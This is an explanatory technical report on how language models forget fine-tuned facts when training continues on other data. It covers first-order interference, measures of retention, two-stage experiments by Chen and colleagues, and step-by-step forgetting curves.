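# How language models forget fine-tuned facts when training continues on other data

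## What it means for a model to forget a fact it was fine-tuned on

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers first train it on a very large and mixed body of text (pretraining), then often train it further on a smaller, chosen set (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, but it can also damage what the model learned earlier. Researchers have studied this damage in neural networks since the late 1980s under the name catastrophic forgetting. Both effects occur when someone teaches a model facts by fine-tuning and then fine-tunes it on something else.

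In *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, on 2,000 random pairs of strings, such as the key e6395973 with the value 8219acf2, until it completed every key with the right value. They then trained the same model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after which it got only 24.4% of the values right. When they used UltraChat, a collection of chat dialogues, for the later training instead, it got 66.6% right. They had deliberately overfitted the model to only 2,000 later examples to cause as much forgetting as they could, and they note that data such as mathematics, code or chat otherwise cause much less.

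### The two stages, and what counts as unrelated data

The weights are the numbers that determine a model's predictions. At each training step, a program computes the loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the text that actually follows, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The program computes the loss only on the current data, so facts missing from that data survive only if the shifts happen not to disturb them.

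The first stage is the fine-tuning run that teaches the facts, and a later stage is any training that follows it on other data. Chen and colleagues use the word factoid for a single subject-relation-object fact, such as who wrote a given book, that can be tested with a short question that has one right answer. Retention is the share of first-stage facts that the model still recalls correctly after the later stage. The test reuses the training questions, which would be a flaw in most of machine learning. It is acceptable here because a random string can't be inferred from other random strings, so there is no generalisation to test.

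Later data count as unrelated when they neither repeat the fact nor contradict it. If a later document gives a person a different hometown and the model switches to the new answer, it would be misleading to call that forgetting, because the model has learned the new information. Repetition is hard to rule out. Chen and colleagues compared their trivia questions with the generic text in some of their training mixtures and found that less than 1.3% of the pairs of named entities overlapped. This figure overestimates repetition, since a passage can mention Russia, Europe and Ukraine without stating which country is the second largest in Europe.

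Data can be unrelated in content but very similar in form. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the hometowns and employers of fictitious people, then on facts about other fictitious people, using the same sentence templates throughout. None of the later sentences are about the earlier people, but the questions look alike and the answers are of the same type. A mathematics problem would differ more in both its wording and its type of answer.

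### Interference to first order

Why should training on one thing damage another at all? The usual account looks at a single step. Write $\theta$ for the weights and $L_{\text{old}}$ for the loss on the first-stage facts. Its gradient $g_{\text{old}}$ is a list with one number per weight, the slope of the loss as that weight increases. The later data have their own gradient, $g_{\text{new}}$. One step of plain gradient descent on the later data, with learning rate $\eta$ (the size of the step), gives

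$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_{\text{new}}.$$

For a small step the old loss changes by roughly its slope times the distance moved, summed over all the weights:

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta') - L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}.$$

The dot denotes the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Its sign alone determines whether the model gets worse at recalling the old facts.

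Suppose a model has two weights and a learning rate of 0.1, and the gradient of its loss on the old facts is (2, 1). If the gradient on the later data is (−1, 0.5), the inner product of the two gradients is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so one training step on the later data raises the old loss by 0.15. The step adds 0.1 to the first weight, which raises the old loss by 0.2, and subtracts 0.05 from the second, which lowers it by 0.05. If the later gradient is (1, 1), the inner product is 3 and the old loss falls by 0.3, although the later data contain nothing about the old facts. If the later gradient is (1, −2), the two gradients are perpendicular and the old loss does not change to first order.

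Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, define transfer as a positive inner product and interference as a negative one. Most fine-tuning uses optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient before applying it, so the weights do not move exactly along $g_{\text{new}}$. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) therefore states the rule for any update direction, using the inner product of the old gradient with the step actually taken. A step perpendicular to the old gradient changes the old loss only by order $\eta^2$.

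Two techniques recur in the experiments, replay and LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Replay mixes examples from an earlier stage into the later one (in a variant, the earlier model generates the replayed text). If a tenth of the later batch consists of old facts, the later gradient in the opposed example becomes 0.9 × (−1, 0.5) + 0.1 × (2, 1) = (−0.7, 0.55), and the old loss rises by 0.085 instead of 0.15. With replay, the later data are no longer unrelated to the old facts. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, an addition of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This restricts the directions in which a later stage can move the model, which helps preserve the old facts only if moving in the remaining directions has little effect on them.

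There is an awkwardness in the first-order account. Chen and colleagues, who use it to motivate their own method, train the first stage until the loss is almost zero. At such a point the old gradient is almost zero too, so the formula predicts almost no change, whatever the later data are. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, drop the first-order term for this reason and keep the next one:

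$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{end}}) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^{\top} H\, \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the total movement of the weights during the later stage and $H$ is the curvature of the old loss, meaning how fast its slopes change from place to place. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a move of 0.1 costs 0.05 in the steep direction and 0.0005 in the flat one. Forgetting then depends on how far the later stage moves the weights and on whether it moves them along steep directions. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) proves that the formula is exact for a squared-error loss on top of fixed internal features. A language model under fine-tuning has neither, so there it remains an approximation.

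The two formulas are consistent. After the first few steps of later training move the weights by $\Delta$, the old gradient changes from zero to about $H\Delta$. If a further step moves the weights uphill on the old loss, the inner product of the old and new gradients is negative, and the step raises the old loss to first order. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) sums these inner products over a whole run, weighted by the learning rates, and derives an upper bound on forgetting that falls as the sum becomes more positive.

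The sign rule explains well what one training step does to a fact, but it is a poor predictor of which facts will be gone after a full later stage. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested a related linear model on language models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They changed the weights slightly in a few chosen directions, recorded the effect on each fact, and extrapolated linearly. For new small changes, the predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.974 to 0.998. But five predictions of actual forgetting based on the same linear model, all registered in advance, failed. In the smallest language model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest one at which they had checked the linear approximation. Their runs also used plain gradient descent, and under Adam the effects stopped being linear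 after about ten steps.

### Four ways of measuring forgetting

The simplest measure of forgetting is exact match, the number of the model's answers that match the correct ones character for character. It corresponds to what a user would notice, but it is coarse, because it gives the same score whether the model ranks the correct answer just below a wrong one or has lost the fact entirely.

The log-probability of the right answer is finer. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted passages about invented things, such as a fortieth government of Mars, into a model's pretraining data and followed the log-probability of a short target phrase at every step. They tested it in the original sentence, in a paraphrase, and in a sentence that combines several statements from the passage. Their measure of what remains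 is retainability,

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell(t) - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}},$$

where $\ell_{\text{before}}$ is the log-probability before the model first saw the passage, $\ell_{\text{peak}}$ the highest value shortly after it last saw it, and $\ell(t)$ the value $t$ steps after that peak. (The peak comes a few steps late because common optimizers spread the effect of a batch over several updates.) A value of 1 means that the whole gain is still there, and 0 that all of it has gone. Su and Zhang use a close relative, the margin, which is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of its strongest rival. It is positive exactly when the model picks the right answer.

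Researchers can also measure the model's average loss on the old text, which is easy to compute and requires no test questions. But the average covers every word, and a few thousand facts take up very few of the words in a large corpus, so forgetting them may barely change it. Another method examines the model's internal activations instead of its output. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read a piece of information from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it.

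An invented example shows how far these can diverge. A model learns that a fictitious person, Ilse Marrowby, comes from Tromsø, along with many similar facts, and is then trained on chat data. Afterwards, it gives Tromsø a probability of 0.30 and Bergen 0.45.

| Measure | Before the first stage | After the first stage | After the later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to the question | Paris | Tromsø | Bergen |
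| Probability of "Tromsø" | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Its natural logarithm | −9.21 | −0.11 | −1.20 |
| Loss per word piece on encyclopaedia text | 2.50 | 2.52 | 2.52 |
| Hometowns that a probe identifies | chance level | 97% | 95% |

The model has forgotten the fact as measured by exact match, but it has kept 88% of its gain in log-probability, since (−1.20 + 9.21) / (−0.11 + 9.21) is 0.88. The loss on old text has not changed, and the probe still recovers nearly all the hometowns. Log-probability can also fall without changing exact match, as it would have if Tromsø had fallen to 0.30 with no rival above 0.20.

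Measurements of real models also disagree in this way. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that left out half of the grammar's rules. The models soon almost stopped producing text that used the missing rules, and their loss on text built from those rules rose. Yet when the preceding text used a missing rule, the models could still use that rule to predict what came next, and their internal representations of it stayed almost unchanged until fine-tuning had run for orders of magnitude more steps. The study tested grammar rules, but measurements can disagree in the same way for facts. Palit and colleagues point out that you cannot tell from accuracy at a single moment whether a fact is erased or hidden, and they saw recall collapse and then partly return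 within the same later stage of training.

### Whose forgetting: new facts, old facts, general skill

A fine-tuned model can lose facts from an earlier fine-tuning stage, facts from pretraining, or a general skill such as predicting ordinary prose. Chen and colleagues mainly measure the loss of facts from earlier fine-tuning. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) is mostly about pretraining facts. It trains a model on a mixture of known and unknown facts and holds out other known facts. Accuracy on the unknown facts measures how much the model has learned, and accuracy on the held-out facts measures how much it has lost from pretraining. Su and Zhang test the loss of both kinds of facts, in one case with invented associations that they first teach the model and in the other with true facts that it could already answer.

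Losing general skill is further removed from forgetting a fine-tuned fact. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) treat forgetting as getting worse at predicting the kind of text the model was pretrained on. Most of their experiments use models with at most 46 million weights. Mirzadeh and colleagues worked with classifiers of handwritten digits.

Many of the available studies measure pretraining facts or general skill, and this report uses them as indirect evidence about fine-tuned facts. Interference works the same way in each case, so findings about mechanism have a fair chance of carrying over. Forgetting rates are less likely to carry over, because a pretraining fact has typically appeared in many documents and wordings, while a fine-tuned factoid may have appeared in only one template. Factoids also do little to reinforce each other. Practice on one arithmetic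 problem helps with the next, but learning one person's hometown doesn't help a model remember another's. A model can lose factoids one by one while still predicting prose as well as before.

### Implanted beliefs

Synthetic document fine-tuning teaches a model a claim through varied documents rather than a repeated question and answer. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages, scripts and other documents as if the claim were true, and developers then fine-tune the target model on them, treating them as ordinary pretraining text. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses 10,000 documents per claim, while Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, use 40,000. One claim in *Believe It or Not* is that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the true figure is nearer 350°F. An implanted belief is a claim that a model treats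 as true because someone deliberately trained it to. Testing for one involves more than checking a single answer. Slocum and colleagues check whether the 450°F figure appears in code for a smart oven, whether the model defends it in an argument, and whether linear probes find it represented like a true statement. An implanted belief can therefore fail in more ways than a factoid can. It is also harder to find unrelated data for it, because many implanted claims contradict what the model learned in pretraining. For example, a later stage of training on ordinary web text is unrelated to the cake claim only if the text contains no recipes.

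## Two-stage experiments: which later training does the most damage

Besides random strings, Chen and colleagues taught their models two other kinds of fact. They took 2,000 questions from PopQA, which covers obscure books, people and places, and 2,000 from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, keeping only those the model could not yet answer. The questions include who wrote *New Lands* (Charles Fort) and which city David Soul comes from (Chicago). They taught each set to a separate copy of the model, then trained that copy on one of nine other datasets in the later stage.

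Four of the nine later datasets consist of facts, all of them new to the model. These are LAMA (short factual statements with a gap to fill), EntityQuestions (questions generated from Wikipedia relations), WebQA (questions from web searches), and new examples from whichever dataset the model learned first. The other five are GSM8K (mathematics problems), MATH (harder mathematics problems), EvolCode and APPS (programming), and UltraChat (dialogues). The table gives retention in per cent for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, an open model of similar size.

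| Later training | Llama, strings | Llama, PopQA | Llama, TriviaQA | Mistral, strings | Mistral, PopQA | Mistral, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More facts from the same set | 0.5 | 49.8 | 45.6 | – | – | – |
| LAMA | 2.1 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 0.1 | 66.9 | 71.6 |
| EntityQuestions | 17.4 | 57.8 | 40.5 | 15.4 | 92.3 | 86.4 |
| WebQA | 33.8 | 72.5 | 68.6 | 29.6 | 89.6 | 91.5 |
| Average after fact data | 13.5 | 47.0 | 39.8 | 15.0 | 82.9 | 83.2 |
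| GSM8K | 24.4 | 19.0 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 96.9 | 4.8 |
| MATH | 27.3 | 92.4 | 87.6 | 1.5 | 96.8 | 99.0 |
| EvolCode | 49.5 | 77.0 | 54.4 | 12.7 | 96.9 | 95.9 |
| APPS | 26.7 | 55.1 | 70.4 | 13.1 | 96.9 | 79.9 |
| UltraChat | 66.6 | 48.5 | 67.6 | 51.9 | 96.7 | 97.0 |
| Average after other data | 38.9 | 58.4 | 57.9 | 16.8 | 96.8 | 75.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that later training on facts does more damage than later training on anything else. The Llama averages support this for all three sets.

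### How far the rule holds

The averages depend heavily on two datasets, LAMA and GSM8K. After training on LAMA, Llama recalls between 2% and 8% of what it had learned, whichever set it had learned first. Without LAMA, average retention of PopQA after fact data would be 60.0%, slightly above the 58.4% after other data. GSM8K lowers the averages for other data because it does far more damage to PopQA and TriviaQA than the other non-factual sets do. With both datasets removed, average retention after fact data and other data is 60.0% and 68.3% for PopQA, 51.6% and 70.0% for TriviaQA, and 17.2% and 42.5% for the strings. Fact data therefore still does more damage than other data, but the effect is weak for PopQA.

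The difference between GSM8K and MATH is the hardest to explain. Both consist of mathematics problems with worked solutions, yet Llama keeps 9.4% of TriviaQA after GSM8K and 87.6% after MATH. There is some doubt about the 9.4% figure. The same paper has a table of replay experiments that includes runs with no replay, which should match the main results. Most do to within ten points, but there Llama keeps 57.6% of TriviaQA after GSM8K. However, Mistral keeps only 4.8% of TriviaQA after GSM8K, so the severe loss is probably not a typing error. Mistral also keeps 96.9% of PopQA after the same training, so GSM8K does not harm recall of trivia in general.

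For Mistral the rule mostly fails. It retains about as much of the random strings after fact data (15.0%) as after other data (16.8%), and it retains more of TriviaQA after fact data (83.2%) than after other data (75.3%), entirely because of GSM8K. It also forgets far less of PopQA and TriviaQA than Llama does. Much of this difference could come from the learning rate rather than the model. Chen and colleagues trained Mistral with a learning rate of 0.00001 and Llama with one five times higher, and smaller steps move the weights less.

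Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of this in an appendix. They write that their factual and non-factual datasets differ in more than one way, that they did not control for all of these differences, and that some datasets do not follow the overall trend. They ask for controlled experiments to isolate the effect of task type.

One uncontrolled difference is how well the model learned the later data. Chen and colleagues aimed for near-perfect accuracy on everything, but the Llama copy that had memorised random strings reached only 5.4% on the APPS programming problems. It still lost 73% of its strings, so the loss was not caused by successfully storing the new data. The copies that had learned PopQA and TriviaQA mastered over 95% of the same problems and forgot less of what they had learned.

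Chen and colleagues also tested facts that Llama already knew from pretraining. They fine-tuned the model directly on the later datasets, then asked it PopQA questions that it had previously answered correctly. It got 27.3% right after LAMA, 18.3% after MATH and 7.4% after APPS. So MATH, which hardly affected newly taught PopQA facts, appears to do much more damage to those known from pretraining. Some of this may be an artefact of exact-match scoring, though nobody has checked. A model that has just learned to write out mathematical solutions may answer a quiz question at length, whereas a first stage of training on short answers would have protected it against that.

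Chen and colleagues also ran a few experiments with two later stages, all starting from the random strings. When both later stages consisted of facts (WebQA and then EntityQuestions), Llama kept 37.0% of the strings. They rightly describe this loss as severe, but Llama kept even less after WebQA alone (33.8%) or EntityQuestions alone (17.4%), so these runs provide no evidence that damage adds up from stage to stage.

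### Counting gains as well as losses

Retention ignores what the model got in exchange. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, had already proposed a measure that includes it. They continued the pretraining of T5, a model with 737 million weights, on about 222,000 recent news articles, and built three sets of test questions. One covers facts that the news cannot have changed, such as Barack Obama's birthplace. Another covers facts that had changed, such as Cristiano Ronaldo's club, and the last covers facts that were new. Their ratio is

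$$\text{FUAR} = \frac{\text{score lost on unchanged facts}}{\text{score gained on changed facts} + \text{score gained on new facts}}.$$

A value of 1 means the model loses as much as it gains, and 0 means it loses nothing. The ratio compares scores, which is not quite the same as counting facts, because the test set for unchanged facts has 17,474 items and the one for changed facts has only 924.

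The sets in Chen and colleagues' experiments each contain 2,000 facts, so the ratio there is the number of old facts lost per new fact learned. When the Llama copy that had learned the random strings trained on LAMA, it lost 97.9% of the strings and learned 95.6% of the new facts, a ratio of 1.02. When the copy that had learned PopQA trained on WebQA, it lost 27.5% of the PopQA facts and learned 98.9% of the new ones, a ratio of 0.28.

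Jang and colleagues also found that repeatedly showing the model the same articles was a major cause of forgetting. This is relevant to the experiment by Chen and colleagues, who repeated 2,000 examples until the model had almost memorised them.

### Similarity, answer format and overtraining

Chen and colleagues suggest that learning new facts damages old ones because the two are similar. Earlier work on neural networks had found that similar tasks interfere more with each other, and a list of facts is more like another list of facts than like a chat dialogue. However, they did not vary similarity, and some of their results count against it as a complete explanation. Llama keeps 49.8% of the old PopQA questions after learning new PopQA questions, which are very similar. It keeps only 7.7% after learning LAMA, which draws on different sources and consists of fill-in-the-blank sentences. Only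 the random strings fit the explanation, with 0.5% retained after training on more random strings.

Answer format might also explain the forgetting. The answers to PopQA, TriviaQA and LAMA are names or short phrases, and a model that has just learned to produce one kind of short answer might produce it for every question. Palit and colleagues attribute sudden, recoverable losses of this sort to a shift that moves all the old facts together. But Chen and colleagues did not change the format of the later data while keeping its content fixed, so this explanation remains a guess for their results.

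Chen and colleagues say that their deliberate overfitting made the forgetting worse, which is plausible, but they give no matching table for shorter training. For most of the fact sets, they also stopped training when the loss fell below 0.0001 rather than after a fixed number of steps. A dataset that takes longer to memorise would then involve more weight updates, and those extra updates might cause the forgetting. They did not test a later stage made of facts the model had already learned, which would have shown whether training on any facts causes forgetting or only training on new ones.

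### New facts and the names they resemble

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* makes that missing comparison, but for facts learned in pretraining and with a single stage of fine-tuning. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, questions about countries, capitals and the origins of artworks. They asked each question twenty times, putting different solved examples before it each time. They counted a fact as known if the model was always right and unknown if it was never right. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on known facts they had left out of training.

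In the first pass or two through the data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts rose to 93%. As it began to memorise the unknown facts, that accuracy fell to 78%. When the researchers trained it on the known facts alone, accuracy stayed at about 96%. In two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell to about 85% with the unknown facts and stayed above 95% without them. The small model's accuracy fell further on facts it had known only patchily, from 64% to 43%.

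Fine-tuning on known facts still did some harm. The model showed traces of knowing some facts that had never been its first answer in any of the twenty attempts. It got about 16% of these right in the test format before fine-tuning, but only 4% or 5% after training on well-known facts alone.

The researchers then restricted which weights could change. When they trained only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, the model learned 1% of the unknown facts and scored 93% on the held-out ones. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, it learned 94% and scored 78%, the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. Intermediate settings gave results between these two. In these experiments, the damage rose with the number of new facts the model learned, unlike in the run where Llama forgot its strings while failing to learn APPS.

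The researchers consider three explanations for why learning one fact might harm another. Fine-tuning might teach the model to answer confidently whether or not it knows the answer, the model might run out of capacity, or new facts might interfere with old ones that it represents in a similar way. To test these explanations, they invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all of them perfectly, but its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million name-like places and by at most 4 points with a million identifiers.

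That is hard to reconcile with the first two answers, since both groups contain equally many unknown facts. An intermediate test adds support for the third. The researchers replaced one or two pieces of each name-like place with pieces of identifiers. They measured how closely the untrained model's representations of the invented places resembled those of real cities, and taught 10,000 facts of each kind.

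| Invented places | Similarity to real cities (cosine) | Accuracy lost on real places (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The proposed mechanism treats the model's store of facts as a single matrix $W$. Each subject $x$ has a vector $k_x$, called its key, and each answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$. The score of an answer is $u_y \cdot W k_x$, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. One training step on a new fact, with subject $j$ and answer $a$, adds $\eta\,(u_a - \bar u)\,k_j^{\top}$ to $W$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. For an old subject $h$, the score of answer $y$ therefore changes by

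$$\eta\;\,u_y \cdot (u_a - \bar u)\;\times\;(k_j \cdot k_h).$$

The first part depends only on the answers and the learning rate, and the second is the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because the keys of Bergadena and Milan point in similar directions. After many such steps, Greece may score higher than Italy for Milan. Over $M$ new facts, the chance of losing an old one rises with the sum of the squared overlaps and falls with the initial margin between the right answer's score and the next highest.

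The account gets the order of the four rows right, but it fails if the overlaps are taken to be the cosines in the table. A million identifiers would then have a summed squared overlap of at least 200,000 (a million times 0.45 squared), while 10,000 name-like places could not exceed 10,000. The identifiers should therefore do much more damage than the name-like places, but they did less. The cosines must include some resemblance that all place names share and that doesn't cause interference. The researchers claim only that the theory predicts orderings.

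Their fix, self-distillation, penalises changes in the model's behaviour. They train for one pass on known facts, freeze a copy of the model, and then continue training on the full mixture with an extra loss term that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the frozen copy. This reduced the drop in held-out accuracy from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned almost as many unknown facts (within 1.5 points). Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well, as did LoRA, with final accuracy between 78% and 84%, against 91% with self-distillation. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and responses, self-distillation reduced the drop in accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7. To protect facts from an earlier fine-tuning stage, the frozen copy would have to come from a model that had already learned them, and the study did not try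 this.

*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports a milder result in the same direction. Memorising synthetic facts about relations such as authors and capitals barely changed the fine-tuned model's representations of older facts, and changed them least for facts about unrelated relations, such as record labels.

Overlap between subjects would explain why learning more random strings erased the earlier ones in Chen and colleagues' experiment, since random strings look much alike. It does not explain why Llama kept only 2.1% of the strings after training on LAMA, whose subjects are real people and places and should have little in common with random strings. Either overlap is not the main cause of that loss, or training on random strings had given the keys an overlap that nobody has measured.

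### The wording of the later facts

A more recent experiment changes only how the later facts are worded. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B invented facts one at a time, merging each update into the weights before starting the next. One was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They presented each fact either as the same statement in two fixed formats or as 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences.

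After training on twenty facts, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen when each fact had been presented as a repeated statement, and 46% when each had been presented through varied examples. Some of the questions require the model to infer something from a fact, such as whether a vessel made of Zorvathine would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. This makes them harder than the questions in Chen and colleagues' tests, so the two experiments' percentages are not comparable.

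Varied examples might help because they store a fact more robustly, or because they do less damage to facts the model has already learned. To test these explanations, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact in either style and then ten more in either style, and repeated the experiment for 24 different first facts. The table shows how often the model still answered questions about the first fact correctly.

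| First fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The style of the later facts changed the result by about 38 points, while the style of the first fact made no clear difference. This is much better evidence about what makes later training harmful than a comparison of GSM8K with LAMA, because both columns use the same later facts in the same order. It also fits Jang and colleagues' finding about repeated articles.

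This result is hard to interpret because the varied examples include questions and answers, so every later fact gives the model some practice at answering questions. A model that has just been trained on the same sentence over and over may have become worse at answering them. O'Neill and colleagues found that many facts on which the model failed every question still had a clearly higher log-probability than before the model learned them, which suggests that at least some of the damage is to the model's ability to answer questions.

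Another experiment tested whether interference would fall if each new LoRA update had to read from directions that earlier updates had not used. The constraint cut the measured overlap between updates by more than half, but accuracy on questions that require using a fact barely changed (44.4% without the constraint, 46.7% with it). This may be because the overlap was already tiny without the constraint.

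### Predicting damage from past damage

If similarity and format explain only part of the pattern, another approach is to look for regularities in the damage without trying to explain it. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) fine-tuned OLMo-7B, a model whose pretraining data are public, on 85 tasks, starting from the original model each time. For each task, they recorded how much the loss rose on about 140,000 passages from the pretraining data. They then asked how complicated the resulting table is, with its 85 rows and roughly 140,000 columns.

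In the simplest case, a table of rank one, each task has one number for how harmful it is, each passage has one number for how fragile it is, and each entry is the product of the two. If one task raises the loss on two passages by 0.1 and 0.2, a task three times as harmful raises it by 0.3 and 0.6. The order of passages from most to least damaged is the same for every task, whatever the task is about. Adding more pairs of numbers, which raises the rank, allows for tasks that are especially harmful to particular passages.

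A rank-one table accounts for more than half of the variation in the OLMo models, and a rank-three table for at least 69%. A rank-three table accounts for over 88% in the older Pythia and MPT models, on a smaller set of tasks, and about 65% in the newer OLMo2. The damage seems to get harder to capture in a low-rank table as models improve. One of the odd patterns that remain is that models forget passages from the programming site Stack Overflow less when they learn to summarise, and more when they learn certain paraphrasing tasks.

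Jin and Ren also checked whether similarity between a task and a passage predicts the damage. They measured similarity by shared vocabulary, the model's internal representations, the inner product of the two gradients, and the inner product of the passage's gradient with the actual change in the weights. No measure's correlation with the damage exceeded 0.1 in absolute value. The last two measures come directly from the first-order account of interference, so their poor results are consistent with the failure of Su and Zhang's predictions.

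Jin and Ren's result may not conflict with the experiment with invented places, where similarity mattered a great deal. That experiment changed one property of the names and held everything else fixed, whereas Jin and Ren compared long passages with whole tasks that differ in many ways. Similarity could have a real effect in the first setting and still be useless for prediction in the second.

Past damage did help predict new damage. For a new task, Jin and Ren fine-tune the model, measure the damage on 30 passages or examples, and predict the damage on the rest from patterns in earlier tasks. In one test they predicted which instruction-following examples OLMo-7B-Instruct would start to get wrong after fine-tuning. Their best method reached an F1 score of 58.2, where 100 would mean finding every such example with no false alarms and random guessing scores 6.4. A simpler model, which adds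 a number for how harmful the task is to a number for how easily the example is forgotten, scored 55.8. For kinds of task that were absent from the earlier data, the best score was 44.1. Using such predictions to choose which old examples to replay reduced forgetting somewhat more than choosing at random.

Their tables describe pretraining text and instruction data, not fine-tuned factoids, and they never trained a model on one task after another. Even so, Chen and colleagues' results for PopQA and TriviaQA have nearly the same simple structure when the later data are mathematics. Llama loses 81% of PopQA after GSM8K and 8% after MATH, and it loses 91% and 12% of TriviaQA. But it loses 76% of the random strings after GSM8K and 73% after MATH, so the strings would have been a very poor guide to the effect of MATH on the quiz questions.

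## Forgetting curves measured step by step

The two-stage experiments test a model only after the later stage ends, so they can't distinguish facts that vanished in the first fifty steps from facts that faded throughout. Chang and colleagues tested after every step, although in pretraining rather than fine-tuning. They used OLMo models, whose developers have published the optimizer states and the exact order of the training data. They resumed pretraining two models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, from checkpoints taken after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens (the word pieces a model reads).

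They inserted 120 of their fictional passages, which GPT-4 had written, into this stream of ordinary text. Forty of the passages appeared once. The other eighty each appeared ten times, at intervals of 100 steps, half of them in identical wording and half in a new paraphrase each time. Each passage replaced part of one of the 2,048 sequences in a batch. The insertions ended within the first 1,000 steps, and ordinary pretraining then continued for another 1,500. In further runs, the researchers reduced the batch to 128 sequences.

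Each passage had fifteen test sentences: five in the original wording (the memorization test), five in paraphrase (the semantic test) and five that combine several statements (the composition test). In one composition sentence, the Martian government reaches a historic agreement with one of the planet's moons, and the model has to supply "Deimos".

The log-probability jumped each time the model trained on a passage and then fell, usually to a level above the previous low. Chang and colleagues measured this decline as retainability, $R(t)$, starting from the highest value within 50 steps of the last insertion. The peak is also delayed in other pretraining runs. In the run that *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes, the loss on a batch was lowest about 25 steps after the model trained on it.

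### A straight line against the logarithm of steps

When Chang and colleagues plotted average retainability against the logarithm of the number of steps, the points lay close to a falling straight line. The line explained more than 80% of the variation for the memorization and semantic tests and more than 65% for composition. In symbols,

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \,\log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}.$$

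The decay constant $a$ is the share of the original gain that is lost each time the number of steps grows tenfold. The paper does not state the base of the logarithm, but it has to be 10, because with natural logarithms the published constants would put retainability above 1 for more than 400 steps after the peak. The table gives $a$ for the 7-billion-parameter model at the full batch size.

| Passages shown ten times | Test | After 170 billion tokens | After 500 billion | After 1.5 trillion |
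|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical wording | Memorization | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Identical wording | Semantic | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Identical wording | Composition | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased | Memorization | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Paraphrased | Semantic | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrased | Composition | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The values in the first row's last column are lower, but the learning rate had also dropped by then. When Chang and colleagues trained all three checkpoints at the same learning rate, the last one forgot no more slowly than the others, so the lower values do not mean that a more thoroughly trained model remembers better.

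They call this relationship a power law, which is misleading as a description of retainability. Under a power law, $R = C\,t^{-b}$, a model would lose a fixed proportion of what remained with every tenfold increase in steps, and would never lose all of it. On the fitted line it loses a fixed amount and reaches zero. The name does suit the probability of the answer. Retainability is a rescaled log-probability, so if training raised the natural logarithm of the probability by $G$ in total, then

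$$p(t) \propto t^{-aG/\ln 10}.$$

If the insertions made an answer 100 times more probable, $G$ is about 4.6. With $a = 0.25$, the exponent is −0.5, so the probability halves each time the number of steps quadruples, until it returns to its value before the insertions.

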